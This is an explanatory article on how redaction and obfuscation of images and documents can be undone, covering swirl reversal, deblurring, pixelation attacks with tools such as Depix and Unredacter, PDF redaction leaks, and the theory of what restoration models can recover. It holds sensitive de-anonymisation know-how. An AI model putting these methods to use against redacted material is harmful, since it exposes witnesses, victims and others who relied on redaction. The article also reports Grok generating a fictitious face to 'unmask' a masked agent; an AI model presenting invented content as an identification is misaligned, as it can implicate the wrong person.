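# Generative models that undo redaction and obfuscation, and the resulting privacy threats

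## How images and documents are redacted, and what undoing a redaction means

Redaction hides or removes part of a document or image before other people see it. Newspapers redact the faces of witnesses, courts redact the names of victims, and people redact account numbers in the screenshots they share. Many of them use obfuscation, which degrades the content, for instance by blurring it, without removing it entirely. Generative models, which are AI models that produce images and text, threaten this protection in two ways. They can help recover whatever a weak redaction left in the file. If nothing recoverable is left, they will still produce a convincing face or name, which may belong to somebody else.

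The best-known recovery of a hidden face, in the "Mr Swirl" case of 2007, did not require a generative model. According to *Case Study* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, German police searching a storage locker in 2004 found several hundred pictures of a man sexually abusing boys. The pictures were also online, with a swirl over the man's face. Specialists at Germany's federal police, the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), "un-swirled" the photographs and produced a recognisable face. INTERPOL (2007) published the picture in a public appeal on 8 October 2007, saying it did not know the man's identity or nationality. More than 350 people responded, and investigators used information from five of them, on three continents, to identify Christopher Paul Neil, an English teacher in South Korea. Thai police arrested him 11 days after the appeal began.

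A swirl filter only moves pixels around. It turns each one about a central point, by an angle that depends on the pixel's distance from that point. In the version that scikit-image's *Swirl* documents (scikit-image is an open-source image-processing library), a point at angle θ and distance ρ from the centre takes its colour from the point at the same distance and the angle

θ′ = θ + φ + s·e^(−ρ/r)

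Here s is the strength of the swirl, φ is a fixed extra rotation, and r controls how quickly the twist fades towards the edge. Since the swirl doesn't change a pixel's distance from the centre, anyone who knows the centre and the settings can calculate each pixel's rotation and reverse it. Interpolating between pixels loses some detail, but very little. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Untwirling a Photoshopped Photo* (2007) that the transformation "isn't lossy".

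Reversing the twist still took some work. In *Undo The Twirl*, the blogger andrewt, an image analyst, pointed out at the time that paint programs use slightly different formulas for the effect. andrewt thought the police had to search for a formula that fit, which would explain the distortion still visible around one eye. The Sun Journal reported that the BKA declined to give details of its process.

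Nobody could recognise the man in the swirled photographs, but the files still contained his face. andrewt added that blur or pixelation would have kept the man free because they destroy information, which is roughly right for coarse pixelation but often wrong for blur. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reconstructed number plates from the blur that a widely used image library applies.

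### What each method leaves in the file

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, giving the closest ones the most weight. A single average reveals little about the original values. Two numbers with a mean of 3 could be 1 and 5 or 3 and 3, as lcamtuf notes in *It's all a blur*. But a blurred image contains thousands of overlapping averages, which can be compared. In the simplest case, a plain average of five pixels in a row, moving the window along by one pixel gives a new average that shares four of its five pixels with the old one. Subtracting the old average from the new one and multiplying by five gives the difference between the pixel that entered the window and the pixel that left it. At the edge of the image, one of those two pixels may already be known, so a program can calculate the other and work inwards.

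The unequal weights of a Gaussian filter complicate this arithmetic, and rounding adds noise. lcamtuf thought that more sophisticated filters could make recovery "borderline impossible". Mahloujifar and colleagues instead started from random noise and adjusted it step by step until blurring it produced the blurred picture they had. Blur is still a standard way of hiding things. In September 2026, Google Photos added a tool named Redact that blurs parts of an image, according to Moon (2026) in *Google Photos' new Redact tool*.

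Pixelation, also called mosaicing, divides an area into blocks and gives each block its average colour. Because the blocks do not overlap, subtracting one average from another cannot recover the detail lost inside each block. A four-by-four grid over a face leaves 16 colours, which show roughly the skin tone, the hairline and the direction of the light. A vast number of different faces would give the same 16 colours. A finer grid keeps more detail, and an image called "pixelated" can have anywhere from 16 blocks to several thousand.

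Opaque fill replaces every pixel of an area with one fixed colour. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this "cropping", although the picture keeps its size. They prove that nothing of the original remains inside the filled area. But the rest of the picture is unchanged, and they give the example of a footballer whose face is covered but whose team uniform and number are still visible.

Synthetic face replacement swaps a real face for an AI-generated one. Whether the file still holds information about the original face depends on the system. *Privacy Blur* treats such replacement as related to opaque fill, but some developers design it to be reversible. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes a method that hides a person from face recognition software and can later recover a face close enough to the original to re-identify them.

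A PDF usually stores text as characters, with instructions for where to place them on the page. A black box drawn over a name is a separate object, and the characters stay underneath, where anyone can select and copy them. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, lists this among three common mistakes that cause most accidental exposures from Word and PDF files. After the US Justice Department released files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in December 2025, readers recovered text in some of them by copying it from under the boxes and pasting it into a word processor. A reporter easily did the same for the Washington Examiner article *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*.

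True deletion removes the characters from the file, but the tool usually keeps the surrounding text in place, which preserves the width of the gap. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools. Two left the full text under the box, while the others deleted it but kept information about its position and width. In Times New Roman, the words "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are equally wide, so a gap that fits one fits all three and rules out most other words.

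PDFs saved from Microsoft Word can reveal even more about deleted text. When Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts letters slightly to correct a rounding error that builds up along each line. If a name is later deleted from the PDF, letters further along the line keep shifts that depended on the deleted ones. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word document reveals about 13 bits of information about a deleted surname. Thirteen bits can distinguish about 8,000 (2¹³) possibilities, enough to identify one employee of a large company.

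### Why a model always returns an answer

A restoration model turns a degraded image into a sharp one. To train it, developers blur, shrink or add noise to copies of sharp photographs, then adjust the model until its outputs are close to the originals. To train an inpainting model, which fills in missing areas, they cut holes in complete pictures and adjust the model until it fills the holes with content that suits the surroundings.

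Many current systems of both kinds are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to photographs and train the model to remove it. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, with the degraded photograph as a guide. Different starting noise may produce a different face.

Through this training, a model acquires a generative prior, a statistical picture of how faces, text or scenes usually look. If the degraded image still determines the distance between the eyes, the restored face may have that distance right. Otherwise, the model uses a typical distance from its prior. Features from either source look equally sharp, so a viewer cannot tell which came from the photograph and which from the training data. An ordinary model of this type also cannot leave a region blank for lack of evidence, because it assigns a colour to every pixel.

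Blurring or pixelating a restored face again and comparing the result with the redacted picture can expose a bad restoration, but a match does not show that the restoration is correct. Mahloujifar and colleagues search for any image that matches the redacted one after the same treatment. For a pixelated picture, the picture itself is a perfect match, because pixelating it again does not change it. Countless other images match just as well. A restoration model differs from this search mainly in producing a match that looks like a photograph of a person, which makes the result more persuasive but no more likely to show the right person.

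### Four results that people confuse

When someone reports that software "unredacted" a picture or a document, any of four things may have happened.

Reversal means computing the original content, or something close to it, from the obfuscated version. The BKA did this when it undid the swirl.

Candidate matching applies the same obfuscation to each of a set of possible originals and keeps the one whose result fits best. Bland and colleagues wrote a program that tries names from a list in the gap of a redacted PDF and reports which reproduce the file. A variant is to train a classifier on obfuscated examples whose originals are known. Both approaches can work even when the obfuscation is irreversible. For text, lcamtuf explains, it is enough that the alphabet is finite and that different letters give different smudges.

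Re-identification links redacted content to the right person, and it doesn't require reconstructing anything. The footballer's shirt is one example. In another, from the Epstein files, Associated Press reporters found names that were blacked out in one document but legible in another version of the same file, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*.

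A fabricated reconstruction, often called a hallucination, is realistic content that the evidence does not support. For example, in January 2026 users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" a US immigration agent in a video from Minneapolis, and Grok generated a face where the video showed only a mask.

An experiment on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a tool may pick the right person from a list of ten even though it can't restore the face, or it may produce a realistic face that doesn't identify anyone.

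### What an attacker may know

An attacker's success depends largely on what they have besides the redacted file. In their reversal attack, Mahloujifar and colleagues assume the attacker knows the exact algorithm, its settings, and the mask, meaning the outline of the altered area. This is a deliberate worst case, but it is plausible. Some organisations publish their obfuscation code along with their images, and an attacker can sometimes find the mask by eye and by trial and error. Knowing the method also makes digital blur easier to undo than the blur in an out-of-focus photograph, for which nobody has the formula. lcamtuf notes that sharpening out-of-focus photographs almost never gives such clean results.

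A redaction is much easier to undo when the attacker has a list of candidates. Thirteen bits of information about a surname are enough to identify it among 8,000 employees, but leave hundreds of possibilities across the US population. For faces, the equivalent is a set of photographs of the people who might be in the picture, which an employer, a police force or a former partner may well have. To train a classifier, the attacker also needs labelled examples obfuscated in the same way. Mahloujifar and colleagues call candidate matching the weaker attack in one place and the stronger in another. Both descriptions make sense, because the attack can only choose among known options but requires the attacker to know more beforehand.

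### Two public claims

The public received two opposite messages about redaction in 2026. *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* appeared in Tech Policy Press in June. In it, anlen and Ivens (2026) wrote that blurring "as we have known it, is over", which, taken literally, means that blurring no longer protects anyone. Both work on human rights documentation, anlen at WITNESS and Ivens at Human Rights Watch. They had put a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial AI tools, which produced plausible faces. They compared blur to an encryption that someone has cracked or soon will.

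Five months earlier, NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* had warned, to the contrary, that AI cannot "unmask" individuals. Hany Farid, a digital image analysis specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details, so a clear picture may still be useless for identifying anyone.

The two disagree less than their headlines suggest. anlen and Ivens accept that their test may not have shown the children's real faces, but argue that it still narrowed the field by suggesting age, gender and ethnicity. This claim about re-identification needs evidence that the suggested traits are correct, which a single test without the original photograph cannot give. They also write that diffusion models are especially good at "reversing or approximating" blur, and the dispute is over which of these the models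 do.

The NPR report concerned a masked face. A mask hides the features beneath it from the camera, much as opaque fill removes them from the file, so Farid's warning applies most strongly there. The warning does not imply that a lightly blurred face is safe. Farid also told anlen and Ivens in an interview that "nothing is fully future-proof". They cite the same Minneapolis picture as proof that AI can make an unidentifiable person identifiable, but the face in it was fictitious, generated by Grok.

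## What theory says can be recovered

Mathematicians call the task of undoing a redaction an inverse problem, because it means working backwards from the result of a process to its input. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, write such problems as

y = A(x) + n

x is the original picture, as a list of pixel values, and y is the redacted one. A is the process that degraded the picture, such as blurring or pixelation. The noise n covers small errors, including those from rounding pixel values to whole numbers. An attacker has y, often knows A, and wants x. The attack's success depends mainly on whether other originals would have given the same y.

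### A picture with two pixels

Take a picture with only two pixels, whose brightness is 20 and 80 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A mild blur gives each pixel 75% of its own value and 25% of its neighbour's:

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 65

The picture becomes (35, 65). The two values still add up to 100, but the gap between them has shrunk from 60 to 30. This blur halves every gap, so a program given the weights can double the gap and recover (20, 80) exactly. Even with rounding, no other pair of whole numbers gives (35, 65).

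With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the same picture becomes (49.4, 50.6), which an ordinary image file stores as (49, 51). This blur shrinks the gap between the pixels to a fiftieth of its size, so the program multiplies the stored gap of 2 by 50 and returns (0, 100). Rounding moved each pixel by only 0.4, but each pixel in the answer is off by 20. Twenty-five pairs of whole numbers, from (0, 100) to (24, 76), blur and round to (49, 51), and nothing in the file shows which was the original. The file still shows that the left pixel was much darker than the right one.

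Plain averaging turns both (20, 80) and (80, 20) into (50, 50), so you cannot even tell from the result which side was darker. Storing the average to more decimal places would not help, because the loss does not come from rounding.

Pixelation averages in this way within each block. A Gaussian blur acts like the 0.75 blur on broad differences, such as that between a dark beard and a pale forehead, and shrinks them only a little. But it acts like the 0.51 blur on fine differences, such as those between single eyelashes, and can shrink them by enormous factors. How much can be recovered depends on the width of the blur and on how precisely the file stores the result.

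### Details that leave no trace

Adding 10 to one of the two pixels and subtracting 10 from the other doesn't change their average. The null space of A is the set of all changes to x that leave y unchanged. For pixelation, it contains every change that preserves each block's average. Such a change could move an eyebrow or narrow a nose, as long as any brightness added to one part of a block is subtracted from elsewhere in the same block. For opaque fill, the null space contains every change confined to the filled area.

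No program can determine null-space details from y alone, however large the model or its training set. If two faces produce the same mosaic, the program receives the same input for both, so its outputs can differ only by chance.

The null space also gives an exact way to divide a picture into what the redacted version keeps and what it loses. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, write the division as

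x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

An image x can be written as x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x, where A is the operation that obscures it, A† is the pseudo-inverse of A (the closest thing A has to an inverse), and I is the identity, which leaves an image unchanged. For pixelation, A averages each block of pixels and A† copies that average into every pixel of the block. The first term is therefore the pixelated image, and the second is the difference between each pixel and its block's average. A two-pixel block with values (20, 80) splits into (50, 50), which averaging keeps, and (−30, +30), which it deletes. According to *Unlimited-Size Diffusion Restoration* (2023), this split "explicitly defines the upper limit of recoverable information".

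That limit applies to what a program can calculate from y. An attacker may also have another photograph, a list of suspects, or general knowledge about faces. Nearly everyone has two eyes, so a model that draws two eyes on a blacked-out face will usually be right, even though the file contains no trace of them. But the model can't determine from the file how this particular face differs from a typical one, and those differences are what identify a person.

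Details can also leave a trace that is too faint to use. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) studied this problem, mainly in medical scans, in *The troublesome kernel* ("kernel" is another word for null space). If a method accurately restores two pictures whose difference lies in or near the null space, it must turn a tiny difference in y into a large one in its output, and it will amplify tiny errors in y the same way. In the 0.51 example, the blurred versions of (20, 80) and (0, 100) differ by only 0.4 per pixel, so a method that restores both also multiplies errors by 50. Gottschling and colleagues proved that neural networks with this weakness can add false details, such as a tumour, or erase real ones. Typical training produces this weakness, whatever the network's architecture.

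### Telling people apart

Since re-identification doesn't require a reconstruction, Mahloujifar and colleagues also ask how much each method of obfuscation helps to make two people indistinguishable. They represent each person by a probability distribution, which covers photographs of that person's face from different angles and in different light. To measure how far apart two such distributions P and Q are, they use the Rényi divergence:

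D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

The sum runs over all possible pictures. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as they overlap less. The order α controls how much weight the divergence gives to pictures that are far more typical of one person than of the other.

*Privacy Blur* states four propositions about this divergence, one for each method:

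| Method | Effect on the divergence between two people |
|---|---|
| Gaussian blur at full precision | Leaves it unchanged |
| Pixelation | Reduces it or leaves it unchanged |
| Pixelation with added noise | Keeps it to at most αW²/σ² |
| Opaque fill | Makes it zero |

The result for blur holds because, at full precision, each blurred picture has exactly one possible original. An ideal observer who knew everything about how the two people look and how the blur works could tell them apart as well in blurred pictures as in sharp ones. Opaque fill makes every picture the same, so even this observer could not tell them apart.

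Pixelation may or may not hide who is in a photograph. Suppose every photograph of Ann has the pixel values (20, 80) and every photograph of Ben has (80, 20). Averaging gives 50 for both, so they become indistinguishable. But if every photograph of Ben is (60, 100), his average is 80 and he can still be told apart from Ann. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the extreme case of an all-black image and an all-white one, which are just as far apart after pixelation. They expect the distributions for real faces to overlap more after pixelation.

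In the bound for added noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each block. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one person's photographs would have to change to match the other's. Doubling σ cuts the bound to a quarter.

The paper states the propositions without proofs, and the bound for noise holds for orders up to 1 but can fail above that. For example, suppose each picture is a single pixel with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and Ann's pictures are always black while one in ten of Ben's is white. With α = 2 and σ = 0.04, the noise level in the paper's experiments, the bound is 125 but the true divergence is about 620. A rare photograph that identifies Ben has little effect on W, which is a kind of average, but a large effect on the divergence at high orders, which the paper associates with stronger privacy.

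All four propositions rest on assumptions that often fail for real pictures. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat the whole image as private and obfuscated, so they leave out clothes, companions and everything else around a face. Opaque fill makes the divergence zero only if the shape of the filled area is also uninformative, and a gap in a PDF that has the width of a particular name is informative. The propositions also compare single images. For ten independent photographs of each person, obfuscated in the same way, the divergence is ten times as large. It stays at zero for opaque fill, but a video gives an attacker many more chances against a mosaic.

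The proposition assumes full precision, so it doesn't strictly apply to images blurred by the library that Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked. That library blurs in three passes along the rows and three down the columns, rounding after each one. Rounding can give different originals the same blurred result, as in the 0.51 example. Their attack still made many blurred digits and number plates readable again.

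### How few bits identify a person

A picture can be far too degraded to restore and still identify the person in it, because identifying someone takes much less information than reconstructing their image. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which can at best halve the number of candidates. Singling out one person among 8 billion therefore takes about 33 bits, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

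A 256 × 256-pixel colour picture with 8 bits each for red, green and blue takes up about 1.6 million bits before compression. A 4 × 4 mosaic of it has 16 colours of 24 bits each, or 384 bits. That is 1/4,096 of the original size, but more than eleven times the 33 bits needed to pick out one person.

A single colour for the whole face carries at most 24 bits, enough for about 16.8 million different colours. If the world's population were spread evenly among them, about 480 people would share each colour, so it can't single out one person from everybody alive. It could still help to choose between ten suspects, which takes only 3.3 bits.

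These figures are upper limits, and nobody has measured leaks of this size. They count the possible files, but that number is a poor guide to how much a file reveals about a person. Neighbouring blocks of a face tend to have similar colours, so each one partly predicts the next. Lighting, a tan or a different camera can change all 16 colours without changing who is in the picture. Only features that stay similar across photographs of one person and differ between people help identify someone.

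Restoring a picture can't add to this information, but it may make existing clues easier to use, for example by producing a face that recognition software accepts as input.

### How a model fills the null space

Wang and colleagues turned the division of a picture into two parts into a method of restoration. They start from the fact that

x̂ = A†y + (I − A†A)x̄

matches the redacted picture exactly, whatever picture one chooses for x̄. With a pixelated face, one could take x̄ from a photograph of a stranger or of a landscape. The formula would keep its fine detail, adjust the average colour of each block, and give a result that still fits the mosaic. A diffusion model's job is to find an x̄ that makes the result look like a real photograph.

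At each step of removing noise, the model estimates the finished picture, and the program then corrects this estimate. For a mosaic, it shifts all the pixels in a block by the same amount, so that their average equals the block's colour in the redacted picture while the detail within the block is unchanged. The program then adds back some noise, less than before, which helps remove any clash between the detail and the corrected colours, and the model makes its next estimate.

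The correction makes the output match the mosaic, so the model needs no special training on mosaics. Wang and colleagues used an existing diffusion model to enlarge pictures by factors of up to 256 in each direction. At that factor, each known colour covers 65,536 pixels. For a blacked-out area, the correction only restores the visible surroundings, and the model invents everything inside.

Many other methods nudge the picture towards a match instead of correcting it exactly. As Jin and colleagues explain, they follow Bayes' rule:

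∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

The term ∇ log p(x) moves the picture towards ones that are typical in general, and ∇ log p(y | x) moves it towards ones that fit the redacted picture. Changes in the null space don't affect the fit, so only the generative prior influences that part of the picture. Jin and colleagues trace unsupported details to the prior's adjustment, which the later correction for fit may not undo.

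They also tried to make that adjustment more conservative by checking how the model behaves on slightly different versions of the picture. In one test, they covered a square of about 128 by 128 pixels in face pictures of 256 by 256. Human judges compared the results with the original and preferred the new method's to a standard method's in 91.1% of the cases that weren't ties. The covered quarter was still entirely in the null space, so the improvement must come from better guesses based on the surroundings.

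The easiest way to see how much freedom the null space leaves is to steer the model on purpose. In *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution*, Gandikota and Chandramouli (2024) shrank face pictures to as little as 16 by 16 pixels, then had diffusion models enlarge them using a written description of the result. By changing the description, they could change the restored face's age, gender or race, or add glasses and curly hair. The faces still matched the same small picture almost perfectly.

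This experiment bears on anlen and Ivens's argument that a restored face narrows down who the person could be by suggesting age, gender and ethnicity. Those traits may come from the prior or from the words the user typed, even when the match is excellent. The 16 by 16 pixels may still reveal something about them, because some of the faces that fit may be much more probable than others. Gandikota and Chandramouli looked for varied faces and did not estimate which was most likely.

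### When a detail counts as fabricated

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of hallucination. Jin and colleagues define it as content that the restoration procedure introduces or greatly amplifies, that looks like a meaningful part of the picture, and that is unfaithful to the original "in a way justified by the measurement model" (the known process A). This definition excludes ordinary blurriness and random specks.

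Hallucinations can be visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot without the original, or plausible details, which only a comparison with the original exposes. Plausible details are more dangerous when someone is trying to identify a person or a car. *Robust-U1* (2026) gives the example of an unreadable number plate that becomes "sharp but fabricated".

Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, define hallucination in a way that they can use in proofs. Suppose that adding a certain detail to the original would give another realistic picture. A method hallucinates this detail if, for a whole set of possible noise values, its output is within a user-set distance of the picture with the detail and further from the true original. They measure distance only in the part of the picture in question, because an average over all the pixels can hide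 a small but important error.

The earlier paper *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) maps errors in the null-space part of a scan separately from errors in the part that the measurements determine. Like the two definitions from 2026, this approach requires the original for comparison. A detail that a model guesses correctly would therefore not count as a hallucination, although it could expose someone just as badly as a recovered one.

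Someone who has only the redacted picture can't apply any of these definitions, but can still ask where a reconstruction's details came from. *DM4CT* (2026), a comparison of diffusion models for CT scans, divides each reconstruction into a part that the data supports and a part that the prior introduced. For a pixelated face, the data supports only the mosaic, and every detail within the blocks comes from the prior.

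### What realism costs

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that when a model has to guess, making its guess more realistic beyond a certain point makes it less accurate.

The two-pixel picture shows why. Suppose that y is 50 and that the original was either (20, 80) or (80, 20), with equal probability. The guess with the lowest average squared error is (50, 50), which is always wrong by 30 on each pixel, a squared error of 900 per pixel. No original looks like that, so a program that returns only realistic pictures has to pick one of the two originals. Half the time it is exactly right, and half the time it is wrong by 60 on each pixel, so its average squared error is 1,800 per pixel, twice as much.

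Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for a broader measure of uncertainty, called entropy power:

N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) · e^(2h(X|Y)/d)

Here h(X|Y), the entropy of the original given the redacted picture, measures how widely the possible originals are spread, and d is the number of pixel values. For a single value with a bell-shaped distribution, entropy power is the variance. They call N(X|Y) the inherent uncertainty of the problem because no restoration method can reduce it.

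They then measure the uncertainty of a restoration by the entropy power of its error. They call a restoration perfectly realistic if its outputs for a given y have the same distribution as the real originals that could have produced y. The error is then the difference between two independent draws from one distribution. By a standard theorem of information theory, the entropy power of this difference is at least the sum of the draws' entropy powers, so it is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For less realistic outputs, the minimum is between one and two times the inherent uncertainty.

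If the inherent uncertainty is zero, as with a blur that a program can undo exactly, doubling it still gives zero. The theorem matters when information is missing. A mosaic's block averages are known exactly, and a single exact value makes the entropy power of the whole picture zero. The formula therefore has to be applied to the null-space part alone, where the same reasoning about two independent draws holds.

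Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that a method can achieve perfect realism while at most doubling the average squared error, so a sharp restored face is not necessarily far off. But among the best possible methods, greater realism reduces accuracy, so looking like a photograph is not a reason to trust a restoration more.

Cohen and colleagues tested models that enlarge photographs and fill in missing areas, and none achieved both high realism and low uncertainty. They couldn't reliably calculate the entropy of whole pictures, so they compared the models by an upper bound on it. The results support the theorem but don't confirm the factor of two.

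### Which details one can trust

A limit for pictures in general does little to show whether one particular scar or digit is real. Iagaru and colleagues start from the feasible set, which contains all the realistic pictures that would give the same y, allowing for noise. The set's diameter is the distance between its two most different members.

In the two-pixel case, the feasible set contains (20, 80) and (80, 20), which differ by 60 on each pixel. Any single answer a program gives will be wrong by at least 30 on some pixel for one of the two originals. The same argument applies to any picture, so the largest possible error is always at least half the diameter. Iagaru and colleagues also proved that a method is certain to hallucinate for some original if its outputs are realistic, fit y and vary little from run to run. This holds for diffusion models as well as older techniques. But under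 the same theory, a realistic output that fits y can't contain a false detail larger than the diameter.

They tested the role of noise on shrunken handwritten digits. The small versions of the most similar digits differed by 0.2 to 0.4 on their scale. A network trained without noise restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, even digits missing from its training set. With noise of 0.3, which can be enough to confuse two similar digits, some restorations were false. Noise of 0.6 produced more false restorations, including a 4 restored as a clear 9. The network was the same in each case, so the errors came from the growing overlap between digits, much as rounding merged 25 pairs of pixels in the 0.51 example.

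People sometimes judge a restored detail by running a model several times and checking whether the detail reappears. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this can make a hallucination look like a confident finding, because the model may not cover all the realistic possibilities. They propose two other tests that don't require the original.

One test, which needs no restoration model, is to search a large collection of pictures for the two most different ones that would both give y. If two such pictures have different details in the same place, no method can tell from y alone which details are real. The search often finds no such pair. Among more than 16,500 slices from brain scans, Iagaru and colleagues found no two that were similar enough after degradation. The search worked for satellite images after they cut them into more than 160,000 small patches. Failing to find a pair doesn't show that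 the details can be recovered, because the collection may lack the right pictures.

The other test examines an existing restoration. The user takes a detail from another picture, removes the part that would show up in y, and pastes the remaining null-space part into the restoration. If the result still looks realistic, the detail could be present or absent without changing y, so nobody should rely on the model's version of it. If removing the visible part ruins the detail, a real one would have left a trace in y, and the restoration is more trustworthy on that point.

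For satellite images, the test showed that no method could tell from the low-resolution picture whether certain buildings were in good repair. Trying to remove a group of houses only blurred them, so the houses had to be there. In brain scans, Iagaru and colleagues could add a cyst that left almost no trace in the measurements, but they could not do the same with a larger mass without visibly changing the mass.

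The pasting test works only if A is known and linear, meaning that A adds up pixel values with fixed weights. Pixelation meets this condition, so the test could show whether a mosaic rules out glasses or a moustache. Iagaru and colleagues did not try it on faces, and someone would still have to judge whether the altered face looks realistic.

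## Experiments on hidden text, digits and number plates

Text is the easiest content to recover from a blurred or pixelated picture. A seven-digit account number has only ten million possible values, while a vast number of faces fit a coarse mosaic. Computers also draw a letter in a given font almost identically every time, so an attacker who knows the font can check a guess by obfuscating it the same way and comparing the result with the picture. There may be only one string that matches.

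Pixelation shortens the search further, because changing one pixel affects only the block that contains it. A program can therefore guess a number more or less digit by digit, with about ten guesses per digit instead of ten million for the whole number. The security company Positive Security (2022) pointed out in *Recovering redacted information from pixelated videos* that a hacker can also use a card number's checksum to test a reading that an AI model has partly invented. The usual checksum is a single digit, so about one in ten random wrong numbers still passes.

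### Reading pixelated text with statistics

In 2007 a blogger named Venkatraman proposed recovering account numbers from pixelated pictures of US cheques by drawing every possible number, pixelating each one and keeping the closest match. *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (Hill, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) compared this brute-force approach with a hidden Markov model. Hill's team used the model to work out a sequence of characters from a row of coloured blocks, much as speech recognition programs had used such models to work out a sequence of sounds from a recording.

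Their program slides a narrow window across the mosaic. Blocks rarely line up with characters, so a window usually covers parts of several. For the number 1324, one window might cover parts of 1 and 3, the next parts of 3, 2 and 4, and the last parts of 2 and 4. Neighbouring windows overlap, so their contents have to agree. "1, 3" can lead to "3, 2, 4" but not to "7, 5". If Sₜ stands for the characters in window t and Oₜ for the pattern of blocks there, the model gives a whole line the probability

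P(S, O) = P(S₁) · ∏ P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁) · ∏ P(Oₜ | Sₜ)

The first product measures how plausible the characters are as a sequence, and the second measures how well they explain the blocks. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the most probable sequence without trying every possible one.

To estimate these probabilities for account numbers, Hill and colleagues rendered 20,000 random numbers in the right font and pixelated them. They trained the model on half, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the rest. They scored accuracy as 100% minus the number of single-character corrections needed, as a percentage of the text's length. They considered English easy to understand at scores of 70% or more. On clean images, both methods recovered account numbers and email addresses over a wide range of block sizes. Accuracy fell once the blocks were nearly as large as the font size, because one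 block could then cover several digits.

The model could recover English sentences from coarser mosaics. With blocks as large as the font size, it scored between 91% and 96% across four common fonts. It could produce readable sentences even when the blocks were a third larger than the font size, where brute force failed. Hill and colleagues explain this with the letters "qu". A block that covers both letters has the same colour for "qu" as for "uq", so the two look identical. The model outputs "qu" because it is far more common in English, but that would be the wrong answer for a password containing "uq". The training and test sentences also came from the same collection of short descriptions of everyday scenes, which probably raised the scores and would help less with an unusual surname.

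The model was also more robust to noise. JPEG compression slightly changes the colour of each block, which caused errors in the brute-force search for the closest colours but not in the model's output. In one test, someone outside the team pixelated the address in an email from Google Wallet and saved the picture as a JPEG. The model returned the correct address, noreply@wallet.google.com, while brute force returned gibberish.

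Both methods require knowing the font, its size, the block size and the position of the text relative to the grid of blocks. Nearby unredacted text often shows the font, and the blocks are easy to measure. Finding the grid position took trial and error, and Hill and colleagues say this is often the slowest part of the work. Scores dropped quickly with every pixel of misalignment.

For blurred text, Hill and colleagues first pixelated the image, which removes small differences between blur strengths, and then applied the same model. It could recover sentences in size 24 text up to a blur radius of 45 pixels. Brute force worked only up to 15 pixels, a blur that people can almost read through. They also recovered the text from every real redacted screenshot they examined, but they don't say how many there were and withheld the examples for ethical reasons.

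### Depix and Unredacter

In December 2020, Sipke Mellema, a security consultant in the Netherlands, released Depix, a tool for this kind of attack. It received nearly 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within days, according to Synced (2020). Depix works by looking for matching image pieces, although Synced called it "AI-powered". According to the documentation of *Depix*, the user supplies a screenshot of a De Bruijn sequence, a string that contains every short combination of the expected characters, in the same font, size and colours as the hidden text. The program then searches the screenshot for pieces that would produce the same blocks as the redacted picture.

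An exact search must also average pixels the same way as the program that pixelated the image, or it will find no matches. According to a later version of the *Depix* documentation, the screenshot program Greenshot averages the stored brightness values, while the image editor GIMP first converts them to a scale proportional to the amount of light. A block that is half black and half white gets a brightness of about 128 from the first method and 188 from the second.

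The security company Jumpsec doubted that Depix worked well on real images. Discus (2022) summarised Jumpsec's conclusion as "minimal risk", because the tool needs specific conditions. In 2021 Jumpsec published pixelated text and challenged anyone to read it. Dan Petro of Bishop Fox, another security company, read it with a new program, Unredacter, and described it in *Never, Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text*.

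Unredacter draws a letter, pixelates it and scores how closely the result resembles the start of the redacted text. It extends each good guess by another letter, and goes back to an earlier guess when no letter fits. After "this is su", for example, both "p" and "q" might look right until the program tries the letters that follow. Petro assumed that the attacker knows the font and its size. The attacker doesn't know the grid position, but blocks of 5 by 5 pixels allow only 25 positions, so the program can try them all.

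Unredacter tolerates some noise because it looks for a close match instead of an exact one. It can still fail if the original program drew the font differently, since tiny differences in letter width add up along the line. Petro spent hours correcting the letter spacing and a row of blocks that was too dark, by trial and error. The search then took a few minutes, and Jumpsec confirmed the answer. One expert's success on one image shows that the attack is possible but doesn't establish a success rate.

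### Why video is easier

In a video, pixelated text usually moves relative to the grid, so the same letters fall into different blocks from frame to frame. For example, a dark stroke on a pale page might have a row of four pixels with brightness values 200, 0, 0 and 200. Averaging them in blocks of two gives 100 and 100, an even grey that hides the stroke. If the text moves by one pixel, the two dark pixels share a block with an average of 0, and the stroke reappears. Over many frames, an attacker collects overlapping averages similar to those in a blurred picture.

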